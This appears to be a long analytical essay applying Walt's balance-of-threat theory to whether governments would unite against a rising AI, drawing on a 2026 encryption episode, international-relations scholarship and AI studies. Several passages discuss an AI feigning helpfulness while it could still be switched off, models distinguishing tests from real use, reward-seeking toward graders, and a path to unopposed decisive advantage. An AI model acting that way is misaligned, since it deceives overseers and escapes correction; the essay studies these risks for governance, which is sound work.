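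On the same day, the NSA and two other American agencies said the discoveries were not an "immediate and widespread threat", although the NSA called them part of a "significant threat" in its notice. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) mentions that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They are compatible if the main danger lies in the future. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later, so a message that must stay secret for ten years is at risk today even if nobody can decrypt it for another five.

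Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and its competitor OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the weaknesses lay in the mathematics and had always existed, but did not affect the new American post-quantum standards, and that the public was in no immediate danger. They did not name the affected algorithms and would not publish their methods or the exact dates. They had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Both also moved up their own switch to post-quantum methods by several years, to the first half of 2027.

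Britain's response was calmer. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, but would not name the algorithms. The NCSC had heard about it from the Americans through classified channels. It kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should change by the end of 2030, though Whitehouse insisted that the dates "aren't optional". About 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. The prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026).

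The American government had also been acting in private. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story that relies on two anonymous sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. Anthropic had been holding back since October. The NSA was considering whether to require security clearances for such work, limit what commercial users could do and see any significant result first. The security expert Christopher Soghoian predicted that such restrictions would fail because foreign companies would carry on, and said there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind.

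Investors in bitcoin reacted fastest. The price fell almost 14 per cent on 3 December, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026), and by early Saturday it was below $41,000. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) reported that this was about half its level on 4 November. Some of the loss came before the warning, so the findings cannot account for all of it. The price rose slightly after the companies' statement but lost that gain by the afternoon.

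Analysts' explanations are more useful than the prices. Standard Chartered halved its 2027 forecast and warned that bitcoin, which has no central authority, might be slow to upgrade. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Bernstein analyst Gautam Chhugani, who compared the price to a bet on whether developers would upgrade before quantum computers arrived. Both were judging how quickly bitcoin's users could replace a vulnerable method.

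### Whom the governments were defending against

The NSA's notice named "adversaries" as the threat, a term it uses for hostile states and others who steal secrets. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and thought it would remain a matter of national security, which also suggests a concern with states. The companies credited the discovery to their researchers and promised to stop their models from "helping" with attacks, a word that implies a human attacker. These officials and executives treated the models as instruments and were concerned about who else might get a similar one.

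Replacing the vulnerable methods was internal balancing, the strengthening of one's own defences. Governments and companies had started it years before because of quantum computers, and the findings led them to speed it up. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, reports that eight firms backed the faster change, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. The last two, whose systems had revealed the danger, were therefore among the government's partners. Washington and London cooperated through an existing intelligence partnership, which dates from the 1940s, rather than a new alliance.

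Stronger encryption is a useful response to AI because it works against any attacker. A government can replace a weak algorithm without first deciding whether it fears China, criminals or an AI system acting for itself. This makes internal balancing much easier to start than an alliance, whose members have to agree on an enemy.

The move to new algorithms also has to be repeated whenever somebody finds another weakness. On 30 November, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published separate research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. The company described the work as theoretical and without consequences for today's systems, but wrote that the results lowered its long-term confidence in one family of lattices. Governments might therefore have to replace the methods they were rushing to adopt. In *Cryptographic agility* (2026), the NCSC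 advised making the ability to change algorithms part of the move. That is sensible, but it accepts that AI will keep finding weaknesses and people will keep rebuilding their systems in response.

The NSA's proposed restrictions went further than replacement, since they would limit what people could do with AI. They might also increase other countries' fear of the United States. The NSA breaks codes, and it would be the first to see new ways of breaking them. A Chinese official could not tell whether it meant to repair the weaknesses or use them. This is Jervis's problem of offensive and defensive forces that are hard to tell apart, and China would probably respond by building the same ability.

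The episode is weaker evidence about how governments would treat a system acting for itself. As far as anyone has disclosed, the models did what their developers asked, and the developers reported the results. Officials had no reason to see the models as opponents.

### A high score on the wrong account

AI already scores high on offensive capability, which weakens the argument that a rising AI would look harmless on all four of Walt's factors. British officials have called this capability a major step change, American officials have rewritten their advice, and bitcoin owners have lost a lot of money. If this factor matters as much as it did to Britain when Germany built its battle fleet, a critic could fairly conclude that opposition should form soon.

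People attribute a tool's capability to whoever they think is using it. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that its engineers had designed to carry nuclear warheads. The launch frightened Americans because the Soviets owned the rocket. The same rocket would have reassured them if an American company had built it first. Similarly, a British minister who reads that a model can break into networks will ask which states and gangs might have it, and may well want British agencies to have it too. The capability adds to the threat from Russia or China, and it makes the American companies that have it more valuable as partners.

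This reply convincingly describes what officials do now. It would be less convincing after an AI system had attacked something without orders, but even then people might look for a human to hold responsible. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and prosecutors charged the employee sitting behind the wheel to monitor it. Unauthorised attacks by an AI system would probably lead first to lawsuits against its developer and demands for a better version. Officials would treat its capability as a threat from the system itself only once they believed that it had chosen the target.

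## Perceived intentions and the AI that seems helpful

Officials will treat an AI system as an enemy only if they think it means them harm. In Walt's theory, perceived intentions often decide the outcome because they can change quickly. A country's size and location hardly change from year to year, and a navy takes a decade to build, but a government can change its mind about a neighbour within a week. Intentions can also outweigh strength. Britain has more than 200 nuclear warheads and North Korea probably has about 50, yet only North Korea's worry US officials. In a note to *Testing theories of alliance formation*, Walt wrote that if two states are equally powerful, others are more likely to align against the one that seems more aggressive.

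Such impressions matter even when they are wrong. Hitler's aims were much the same in March 1939 as in September 1938, when Britain and France let him take the Sudetenland at Munich, but by March their opinion of him had changed. Walt writes in another note that the sluggish response to Nazi Germany "vanished once events dispelled any confusion about Hitler's ultimate aims". He gives this as an example of a misperception that did not last, along with the postwar belief that Britain was still a superpower.

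The German occupation of Prague corrected the mistake about Hitler because his earlier justification could not explain it. He had said that his previous demands were meant to bring Germans into the Reich, but most of the people living in Prague when his army entered on 15 March 1939 were Czechs. Britain guaranteed Poland's independence sixteen days later.

### How governments judge a rising power

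Governments consider both whether a rising power could hurt them and whether it would want to. Goddard (2018), in *When Right Makes Might*, calls these the politics of harm and the politics of interest. Evidence about harm includes the size of a country's forces, where it stations them and whether they suit attack or defence. Japan appeared restrained when it accepted limits on its navy in the 1920s, but not when it invaded Manchuria in 1931. Evidence about what a country wants includes its ideology, its form of government and its stake in the existing order. Optimists about China have argued that a country with so much invested in the world economy has no reason to overturn it.

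Past conduct is evidence on both questions, but some actions are stronger evidence than others. Scholars call an action a costly signal if it would hurt a state with hostile aims much more than a peaceful one. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government that planned to invade West Germany would have needed those divisions.

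Bayes' rule shows how much an observer should learn from such an action. Let *h* be the probability, in the observer's opinion, that the rising power is hostile. Suppose a peaceful power would take the action with probability *p* and a hostile one with probability *q*. After seeing the action, the observer should put the probability of hostility at

*hq* / (*hq* + (1 − *h*)*p*)

Suppose the initial probability of hostility, *h*, is 20 per cent and a peaceful power would certainly take the action. If a hostile power would take it only 10 per cent of the time, seeing the action lowers the probability of hostility to about 2 per cent. If a hostile power would take it 95 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to about 19 per cent, so the observer learns almost nothing.

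Real governments rarely know *p* or *q*, and Goddard argues that even an invasion can be ambiguous, because a state may conquer territory out of fear or ambition. She gives cases in which governments ignored signals that required real sacrifice and reacted to ones that required little. The United States largely disregarded Nikita Khrushchev's cuts to the Soviet army and responded more strongly to his revolutionary speeches. *Can rising powers reassure?* (2025) points out that there is little rigorous evidence on how much behaviour and rhetoric each contribute to perceived intentions.

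Some scholars doubt that any of this evidence is good enough. In *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), the political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues that great powers can rarely if ever be confident that others mean well, because the information they would need is too hard to get. He calls this view intentions pessimism. It may be sound advice, but governments often act as though they were much more confident.

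### What leaders notice and what they put off

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how governments form these judgements in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013). She tested whether observers rely on an adversary's costly behaviour (such as withdrawing from a foreign war), on its military capabilities, or on whatever their own expectations and jobs lead them to notice. Her cases were American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, as well as interviews.

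The selective attention explanation fitted best. Leaders gave great weight to vivid evidence, especially their impressions of people they had met. Intelligence services concentrated on weapons, which they had the staff and data to count. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with Yarhi-Milo, leaders often ignored their own experts' assessments.

After his first meeting with Hitler, in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that "here was a man who could be relied upon". Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983, but after several meetings with Gorbachev he said in Moscow in 1988 that he had been talking about another era. Both men trusted their personal impressions, though Reagan's was much more accurate.

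Leaders' existing beliefs also affect what they learn from another state's behavior. Yarhi-Milo explains that a hawk may dismiss even a concession that requires a major sacrifice as a trick or a result of economic trouble at home, while someone less suspicious sees goodwill. People judge AI similarly. A researcher who already fears a system may see its politeness as cunning, and an enthusiast may dismiss its misconduct as a bug.

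Leaders may also have little reason to look closely. In *Over the Horizon* (2017), the political scientist David Edelstein argues that leaders who care mainly about the next few years tend to cooperate with a rising power, because the gains are immediate and any danger comes later. His cases, listed in the Modern War Institute's review *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, include Bismarck's Germany and Britain's response to the rise of the United States. Edelstein said in Georgetown College's *Summer Reading* (2018) that he had found a lot of cooperation early in such relationships, although scholars had learned to expect conflict.

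Uncertainty about the rising power makes delay easier. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate* describes the problem as a "now-or-later dilemma". A government can spend resources confronting a danger that may never arrive, or wait and perhaps face a larger one. Deng Xiaoping's advice that China hide its capabilities and bide its time encouraged others to wait.

The Modern War Institute reviewer complains that Edelstein does not explain how to measure a leader's time horizon. Without a measure, an analyst can too easily call every leader who cooperated short-sighted. Still, Edelstein's account suits AI well. A minister who approves an AI system for hospitals this year can expect shorter waiting lists before the next election, but any danger from the system may come long after the minister has left office.

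### The reasons a rising power gives

Goddard argues that governments listen to how a rising power justifies its actions. If its reasons fit accepted rules, they conclude that its aims are limited, and they accommodate it. If it rejects the rules, they prepare to resist.

One of Goddard's cases is the crisis of 1863–64 over Schleswig and Holstein, two duchies under the Danish king. Conservative governments could see Prussia's intervention as a defence of dynastic rights, while nationalists could see it as a defence of German speakers. The other great powers let it proceed, and by 1871 Prussia had united Germany under its leadership. Hitler's appeal to self-determination worked on Chamberlain in a similar way. Goddard dates the change in British policy to late 1938, after Munich but before German troops entered Prague.

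Reviewers in *Roundtable XI-14* (Krebs, Edelstein and colleagues, 2020) questioned how much a rising power's stated reasons influence other states. Carla Norrlof argued that many British policymakers shared the Nazis' racist outlook and so did not see Nazism as a threat to world order. Edelstein called the politics of legitimation "the politics of avoidance", because leaders who want to avoid a confrontation can choose a friendly interpretation of what the other side says. He also doubted that clever rhetoric could overcome enough contrary evidence. China cited the law of the sea to justify building islands in the South China Sea, but an international tribunal found that it had broken that law, and its neighbours were not reassured.

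These objections limit Goddard's argument but do not refute it. A good reason probably works best on those who already have a motive to accept it, such as a government whose tax office, army and largest companies all use the system it would have to oppose.

### What a helpful assistant's record shows

AI assistants have a record of useful work, such as writing code, translating letters and helping with homework. When one of them deletes a customer's files or invents a court case, people generally treat it as a fault and wait for a better version. A diplomat who learns that foreign soldiers have crossed a border asks who ordered it, but a software engineer investigating an AI's mistake looks for a flaw in its instructions or training.

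More than a billion people use AI, and their many satisfactory conversations can also make a model seem better tested than it is. Copies of one model share the same training, so a million ordinary conversations may reveal little more about its aims than a hundred do. A system that wanted power would also have reason to serve people well while they could still switch it off, so good conduct while it is weak proves little about its aims.

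Ideology is even weaker evidence of an assistant's intentions. Revolutionary governments often announce their ambitions, as the Bolsheviks did when they founded the Communist International in 1919 to spread revolution abroad. An assistant has no manifesto, and if a user asks about its goals, it usually replies, as its developer trained it to, that it wants to help or has no goals of its own. Its military posture is no more revealing, since the same skills can be used to repair networks or attack them.

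It is hard to say what would count as a costly signal from an AI system. Gorbachev sent one by giving up divisions he could have kept. When an assistant refuses to help with a cyberattack, its developer has usually trained it to refuse, so the refusal is better evidence of the developer's intentions than of the system's. A system would reveal more about its own intentions if it told a bank that it had undetected access to the bank's network and asked the bank to revoke that access. Even then, the bank could not be sure that the system had reported everything.

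AI assistants are very good at giving reasons. In Goddard's theory, a power has an advantage if it can appeal to several audiences at once, an ability she calls multivocality. Prussia had to satisfy both conservatives and nationalists, who could read each other's newspapers. An assistant explains itself to each user privately, in that user's language and usually in agreeable terms, so users would seldom notice if its explanations conflicted.

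On this evidence, most assistants would score low on perceived hostility. A helpful system with harmless aims would get the same low score as one that was waiting for a chance to do harm.

### Warmth, competence and attachment

Work by the psychologist Susan Fiske and others suggests that people judge strangers mainly on warmth (whether they have good intentions) and competence (whether they can act on those intentions). These roughly match perceived intentions and capabilities, which Walt lists separately.

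*Humans Perceive Warmth and Competence in Artificial Intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) reports nine studies with 3,300 participants, in which warmth and competence featured prominently in people's impressions of AI. Participants rated a system as warmer when its goals matched human interests, and as more competent when it worked without human direction. These ratings predicted how willing people were to cooperate with an AI player in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray.

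The same researchers reported a second experiment in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (2024). In it, 501 people played a cooperation game with several AI agents, said which agents they preferred, and chose whether to play again with the same agent or alone. Their impressions of the agents' warmth and competence predicted these choices better than the agents' performance did.

By this measure, American opinion of AI was improving. Cheng, Lee, Rapuano and colleagues collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from a nationally representative sample over twelve months for *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), and used language models to score how warm and how human each one made AI sound. The warmth score rose by 41 per cent and the human-likeness score by 34 per cent, and both helped to predict whether people trusted AI. Some of the metaphors were unflattering, as the title suggests,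 and the study is too old to cover the latest assistants.

Developers can also make a model seem warmer without making it more trustworthy. In *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) retrained five language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The retrained models made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often, including in medical advice, and were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. If people judge a model's intentions by its warmth, a developer can make those intentions seem better by changing the model's tone.

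Attachment to AI is now common among young people. 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though it is hard to tell from the study which came first. About 93 per cent of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI had not replaced other people for most of them.

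Adults are giving AI agents access to their accounts. Mark Zuckerberg announced on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's personal agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). On 2 December OpenAI opened its own agents, Dots, to customers who pay $20 a month. Dots can send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

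These figures are better evidence of convenience than of trust. People give their passwords to companies they dislike, and many AI users tell pollsters that AI worries them. But a person who lets an agent spend money probably does not think of it as an enemy. Ministers and diplomats use such products too. If leaders rely on vivid personal impressions, as Yarhi-Milo found, experience with a patient and useful assistant could influence a president more than a technical briefing about its possible aims.

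### What specialists can see

Specialists have evidence that ordinary users lack. Some of it concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a grader scores a model's answers and the model is adjusted to earn higher scores. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they and its users want, but it may instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. The two are hard to tell apart as long as the grader rewards what developers and users want.

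In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether a model sides with its grader or with its users or developers when it believes they want different things. They taught this belief to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader.

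This result shows that a model can help people without doing so for their sake. A restaurant that cleans its kitchen only for the health inspector would look as clean on inspection day as one that always cleans. But the researchers left out the safety training that a released product would get, and they planted the beliefs themselves. The model was also seeking a high score, which is very different from seeking power over a government.

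Other researchers try to infer a model's aims from its internal activity. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that a full account of how a model worked had proved difficult, and that his team would concentrate on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text was going better, and Anthropic already based some of its monitors on such tools. But the team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

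For a foreign ministry, the closest equivalent is an intercepted message. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a telegram proposing an alliance with Mexico against the United States. British codebreakers read it and passed it to the Americans, who published it on 1 March. Many people suspected a forgery until Zimmermann admitted two days later that it was genuine.

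Findings about AI models have none of these advantages yet. A tendency to please graders does not identify a country that the model means to harm. A translation of the model's internal activity may be wrong, and asking the model would not settle whether it is. The developer also controls the evidence, so American and Chinese officials would each have reason to doubt a company from the other country that said its model was safe.

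A ministry could still use such findings as a reason to distrust good behaviour it could not otherwise check. For now, it would more likely send them to the product-safety regulator. They would be much stronger evidence of intent if laboratories in rival countries replicated them on released models, and if the aims the tools showed in a model matched something harmful it later did.

### The case that a low score is correct

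Most models may behave well because their training has largely worked. Neighbours can only guess at the aims a foreign government chooses for itself, whereas developers spend months shaping a model's behaviour, test it before release and correct faults afterwards. If they have succeeded, a low score for hostile intentions is accurate. Forming an alliance against such a system would waste money, deprive people of useful services and perhaps increase hostility between the countries involved.

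Friendly judgements about rising powers have sometimes been right. Goddard describes how Britain chose to accommodate the United States in the early nineteenth century, though it could have treated the country as a revolutionary danger and the two had fought a war as recently as 1812. A century later, American troops were fighting beside British ones in France. If Britain had resisted every rising power, it would have lost its most important ally.

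Supporters of this view can also reply to Højmark and colleagues that a run without safety training is a poor guide to models that have had it. This is fair, but it leaves open how well the training would work in situations that developers did not prepare for. Ordinary use provides little evidence about that, because users mostly ask for things the developers expected. Tests could provide more, but Bengio and his colleagues reported in their 2026 review that models had become better at telling a test from real use, and a system that suspects a test has reason to behave well.

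Governments might learn more about an AI system's intentions by reducing what it can gain from good behaviour. Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* uses a mathematical model of relations between rising and declining states to suggest that limited containment, short of war, reduces a rising state's incentive to fake cooperation, which makes cooperation better evidence of good intentions. Similarly, a government could decide in advance that no AI system will control its power grid or payments for the next five years, however well it performs. A system that was pretending would then gain less from the pretence, at least during those years. But if the system was harmless, the country would have gone without its help unnecessarily.

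The belief that AI is friendly may be true even though most people who hold it have poor evidence for it. Walt's theory predicts the same response whether or not the belief is true, because governments act on what they believe.

### The charge that threat explains too much

Perceived intentions are also the biggest problem for Walt's theory. In *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, Legro and Moravcsik (1999) accused him and several other scholars of weakening realism while claiming to improve it. Earlier realists had distinguished themselves by arguing that material power shapes what states do, whatever their ideals. Legro and Moravcsik objected that Walt still called his theory realist even though it let beliefs about intentions override power.

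They thought this was a large concession, because liberals and others had long argued that ideology and forms of government affect how states see each other. After 1945, for instance, the West European democracies saw one another as less threatening than the Soviet Union. They thought Walt's theory could accommodate almost any reason for an alliance except irrationality or pure altruism. They also quoted his statement that the most important source of power in the Arab world had been the ability to manipulate one's own image and those of one's rivals, which makes power depend partly on belief.

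Legro and Moravcsik's other complaint was that the theory is hard to prove wrong. Walt admitted that "one cannot determine a priori" which source of threat will matter most in a given case. If the industrial countries had sided with Moscow in the Cold War, a defender of the theory could presumably have explained their choice as a response to American power. Legro and Moravcsik asked how anyone could tell, even in principle, whether such a case confirmed the theory.

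A related worry is that scholars may infer a perceived threat from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, concluding that a state seemed threatening if others allied against it and harmless if they did not. Walt's account of why no coalition formed against the United States after 1991 may have this problem unless there is separate evidence that others thought the country benign. In a similar dispute in 2000, Legro and Moravcsik asked how Wohlforth, who had used leaders' perceptions as his best guide to real power, could know that those perceptions were accurate without inferring it "backward from outcomes".

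*Brother, Can You Spare a Paradigm?* (2000), by Feaver, Hellmann and colleagues, contains several scholars' replies. Schweller argued that power is useful for almost any purpose, so nobody can predict how a state will use it without knowing what the state wants. He added that older realists, including Hans Morgenthau and Henry Kissinger, had also distinguished satisfied states from ambitious ones. Gunther Hellmann thought the quarrel was mostly about labels and that letting Walt call himself a realist would do little harm. Peter Feaver proposed testing realism by whether states suffer when they ignore the balance of power. He recognised that this test could also become circular if scholars called a policy unwise only because it had failed.

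Walt had already answered a similar charge from John Vasquez in *The Progressive Power of Realism* (1997), where he argued that disagreement among realists was not a sign of decay. A later post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva defended Walt differently, arguing that he could add other influences without contradicting Waltz, who had claimed only that the lack of a world government "shape[s] and shove[s]" states. But the post also warned that the more realists rely on perceptions, the less the lack of a world government explains.

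Legro and Moravcsik answered that they accepted combining power with beliefs but objected to calling the result a success for realism, because that hides which of the two explains the outcome. They seem to be right. For AI, however, the theory's name matters much less than their distinction between the two causes. If beliefs about intentions can outweigh power, then predicting when governments will unite requires knowing how officials form those beliefs, as well as counting chips and testing models.

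### Measuring perceived intent without circularity

Analysts can avoid circularity if they have evidence of what officials believed before they acted. Walt sometimes had such evidence. According to *Testing theories of alliance formation*, the Shah of Iran told American officials in 1943 that an American guarantee would help to counter "the ever-growing Soviet threat". He said this three years before the crisis of 1946, so nobody had to infer his fear from his actions during the crisis.

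Statements like this may be unreliable, because a ruler who wants help has reason to exaggerate the danger. Walt quotes a French official at the World Bank who, early in the Cold War, observed that fear of communism was bringing Europe a great deal of American aid and said, "We must keep up this indispensable Communist scare." Private assessments are therefore better evidence than appeals to a possible protector.

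A measure of AI's perceived intentions would also have to separate intentions from related concepts. *Understanding the Challenge of China's Rise* argues that scholars should define intentions separately from motives, goals and aspirations. With AI, the more common confusion is between intentions and capability. Somebody who tells a pollster that AI is dangerous may fear job losses, terrorists or a Chinese cyberattack without thinking that any AI system has hostile aims.

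Researchers could instead ask officials in several countries the same question every year, such as what they would expect a particular system to do if nobody could switch it off. They could sort the answers into Yarhi-Milo's three categories for states: actively expansionist, opportunistic, or content with the status quo. They could also record each time an official in an intelligence assessment or committee hearing attributed an aim to the system itself rather than to its developer, its user or a rival government. The people classifying the answers and documents should not know which countries had acted against AI, because their expectations might lead them to see hostility in those countries' responses.

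The theory would then predict that, among governments with similar exposure to AI and similar opportunities to act, those that attributed more hostile aims to a system in one year would do more to oppose it in the next. If they did not, Walt's fourth factor, perceived intentions, would explain little of their behavior. If governments opposed a system that few officials thought hostile, they must have had another reason, perhaps its power alone or fear of the people using it. December's move to new encryption would not count as opposition to AI, because the officials involved named other adversaries.

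Such a study would probably find at first that many governments have never assessed the system's intentions. These governments would not join an alliance against it, and neither would a government that has examined the system and judged it friendly. But a government that has done the examination has staff who could notice if the evidence changed, while the others may have nobody assigned to the question.

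## The argument that a rising AI would provoke no alliance, premise by premise

Governments that have never asked what an AI system wants have little reason to unite against it. This is part of a longer argument, which uses Walt's theory to predict that an AI could rise without provoking an alliance:

1. Governments form alliances against what they perceive as threatening.
2. How threatening something seems depends on its aggregate power, proximity, offensive capability and perceived intentions.
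3. A diffuse AI that has no territory and seems helpful scores low on most of these factors.
4. So no alliance forms against it while it rises.
5. So it may reach a decisive strategic advantage unopposed.

Step 4 does not strictly follow, because governments can ally without perceiving a threat. Schweller's ambitious states, for example, join alliances for profit. Governments can also turn an existing alliance on a new enemy. NATO's founders had the Soviet Union in mind in 1949, but its members first invoked their promise of mutual defence on 12 September 2001, the day after al-Qaeda attacked the United States. Governments that already shared intelligence or controlled chip exports together could take on an AI system in the same way. They would still need a reason to do so, and a perceived threat is by far the most likely one, so this gap weakens the argument only slightly.

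### How reliably threatened states form alliances

If governments often fail to ally even against dangers they can see, an AI system hardly needs to look harmless to avoid provoking an alliance. In *Balancing in Neorealism*, Parent and Rosato (2015) found that great powers since 1816 had routinely armed to keep up with their rivals and promptly copied major military innovations. But they found almost no firm peacetime alliances against a rival, and great powers with allies generally doubted that they could rely on them.

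Whether there were "almost no" alliances depends on how firm an alliance must be to count. France and Russia formed one against Germany in 1894, when Europe was at peace, and both kept to it in 1914. Walt's findings are also compatible with this claim, because most of the Middle Eastern states he studied were too weak to match their enemies alone and so needed allies more than great powers do. But the record of the great powers matters more for a rising AI, since the United States and China have most of the computing power and the leading developers.

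Copying a rival's weapons may also be a poor defence against an AI. After Britain launched the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, Germany started building similar ships the next year, and none of them added to British strength. But if a government responded to a powerful AI system by building another with similar data and methods, the new system might have the same faults, and the two might cooperate. If the government instead bought more access from the original developer, it would be paying for the growth of the system it wanted to offset. Internal balancing helps only when the new strength does not depend on the AI, as with staff who can run a power station by hand.

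Schweller's book *Unanswered Threats* (2006) is about underbalancing, his term for when states respond too weakly to a dangerous rival. According to a review in E-International Relations, he blames domestic politics. Leaders may disagree about the danger or what to do about it, or split into hostile factions. The public may be too divided to make sacrifices, or the government too insecure to ask for them. Britain improved its air force and air defences in the 1930s but put off wider rearmament, because leaders feared for social stability and voters in the Depression wanted the money spent at home. French politicians could not agree on whether Hitler was bluffing, whether only the threat of war would stop him, or whether he would leave the West alone if he got Eastern Europe.

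An earlier French case is a closer parallel to AI. Between 1877 and 1898 France did little to balance against Germany, partly because republicans and opponents of the Church feared that a stronger army would help royalists and Catholics regain power. Legislators today might agree that an AI system was dangerous but still refuse to grant emergency powers to seize data centres because they distrusted the president who would use them.

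Schweller's theory gives a second argument for step 4. The governments he describes failed to respond to dangers that at least some of their leaders could see, so no alliance might form even against an AI system that looked threatening. He also argues that states may leave a dominant power alone because they see their own well-being as "inextricably tied up with the well-being of the hegemon". A country whose banks and hospitals all ran on one AI system might see its well-being the same way. However, his definition of underbalancing is easier to apply in hindsight, because it requires an aggressor that nobody could have appeased. British leaders disagreed in 1937 about whether Hitler was one.

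Abb (2013), in *What drives interstate balancing*, a working paper from the German research institute GIGA, tested such explanations statistically. Abb chose 18 pairs of states with a territorial dispute that had led to fighting with a hundred or more deaths, so that the weaker side had an obvious reason to feel threatened. The study compared what the weaker state did each year with the previous year's gap in power between the two sides, how democratic the weaker state was, and the share of the economy its government spent, which Abb used to measure the strength of its institutions.

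Domestic conditions often mattered more than the power gap. When the gap widened, the weaker state tended to spend more of its national income on the military but have fewer soldiers relative to its population, which is hard to explain. Alliances were the hardest response to predict. Neither the power gap nor the form of government predicted them well, and the clearest pattern was that states with weak institutions relied more on allies. The measure of alliances covered only formal pacts and missed arms supplies and informal support, which may explain the poor result.

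Abb's study cannot show whether threat explains balancing better than power does, because every state in it faced a similar kind of threat. It does show that a neighbour's claim to a state's land did not by itself determine how that state responded. An AI system that claimed no land would not have qualified for the sample.

These findings make it more likely that no alliance would form against a rising AI, but they also make the prediction depend less on Walt's theory. If great powers seldom ally against anyone in peacetime, the AI's harmless appearance isn't needed to explain the lack of an alliance. The practical advice also changes, because convincing evidence that a system was dangerous should bring governments together on Walt's account but might only lead to disputes within each parliament on Schweller's.

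### How the four factors combine

Whether a system that scores low on most of the factors looks harmless depends on how officials combine them, and Walt never chose a method. Officials might in effect average the scores, so that a high score on one factor makes up for a low score on another, or multiply them, so that one very low score makes the whole threat seem small.

Each factor gets a score from 0 to 1, with 1 the most alarming. The scores below are invented to illustrate how the two rules differ. The AI appears twice, with a low proximity score for officials who judge proximity by territory and a high one for officials who judge it by access.

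| | Power | Proximity | Offence | Intentions | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansionist neighbour | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Helpful AI, nearness as territory | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.004 |
| Helpful AI, nearness as access | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.035 |
| Hostile-looking AI, nearness as territory | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Hostile-looking AI, nearness as access | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.32 |

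Products of fractions are always small, so it is more useful to compare the AI's product with the neighbour's than to judge it alone. If nearness means access, the helpful AI's average score is about 70 per cent of the neighbour's, but its product is only 8 per cent of the neighbour's. An official would already be worried about the AI after averaging the scores, but would hardly notice it after multiplying them.

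If the AI's intentions then came to look hostile, the official who multiplied the factors would change their mind only if they thought of nearness as access. The AI's product would then rise to nearly three-quarters of the neighbour's. If they thought of nearness as territory, it would still be only about 7 per cent of the neighbour's, so even a plainly hostile AI would seem a remote problem.

Neither averaging the factors nor multiplying them fits all the known cases. For most of the twentieth century the United States was very strong, bordered Canada and could have invaded it, but was friendly. Averaging would rate it a serious threat, yet Canada joined it in NATO and a shared air defence command. Multiplying gives the right answer for Canada but the wrong one for Gaddafi's Libya. Libya was so weak and so far from the United States that its product would be tiny, yet American aircraft bombed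 it in 1986.

Officials may instead ask first whether another power is hostile, and consider its strength and location only if they think it is. This would explain why Canada did not resist the United States and why Washington did not ignore Libya. Officials would then scrutinize a helpful AI no further, however powerful it was, but would watch a hostile one closely wherever its servers were. This rule is a guess from two cases, and an analyst who chose it after seeing the outcome would again be open to the charge of circular reasoning.

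Three laboratory experiments in Spain and the United States, reported in Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero's *Identity, Power, and Threat Perception* (2007), offer some independent evidence. Participants perceived more threat when their own side was militarily weaker, and less when they shared an identity with the other side. In two of the experiments, the effect of power depended on identity, and vice versa. These two results count against a simple average, which would produce no interaction, but factors can interact without being multiplied.

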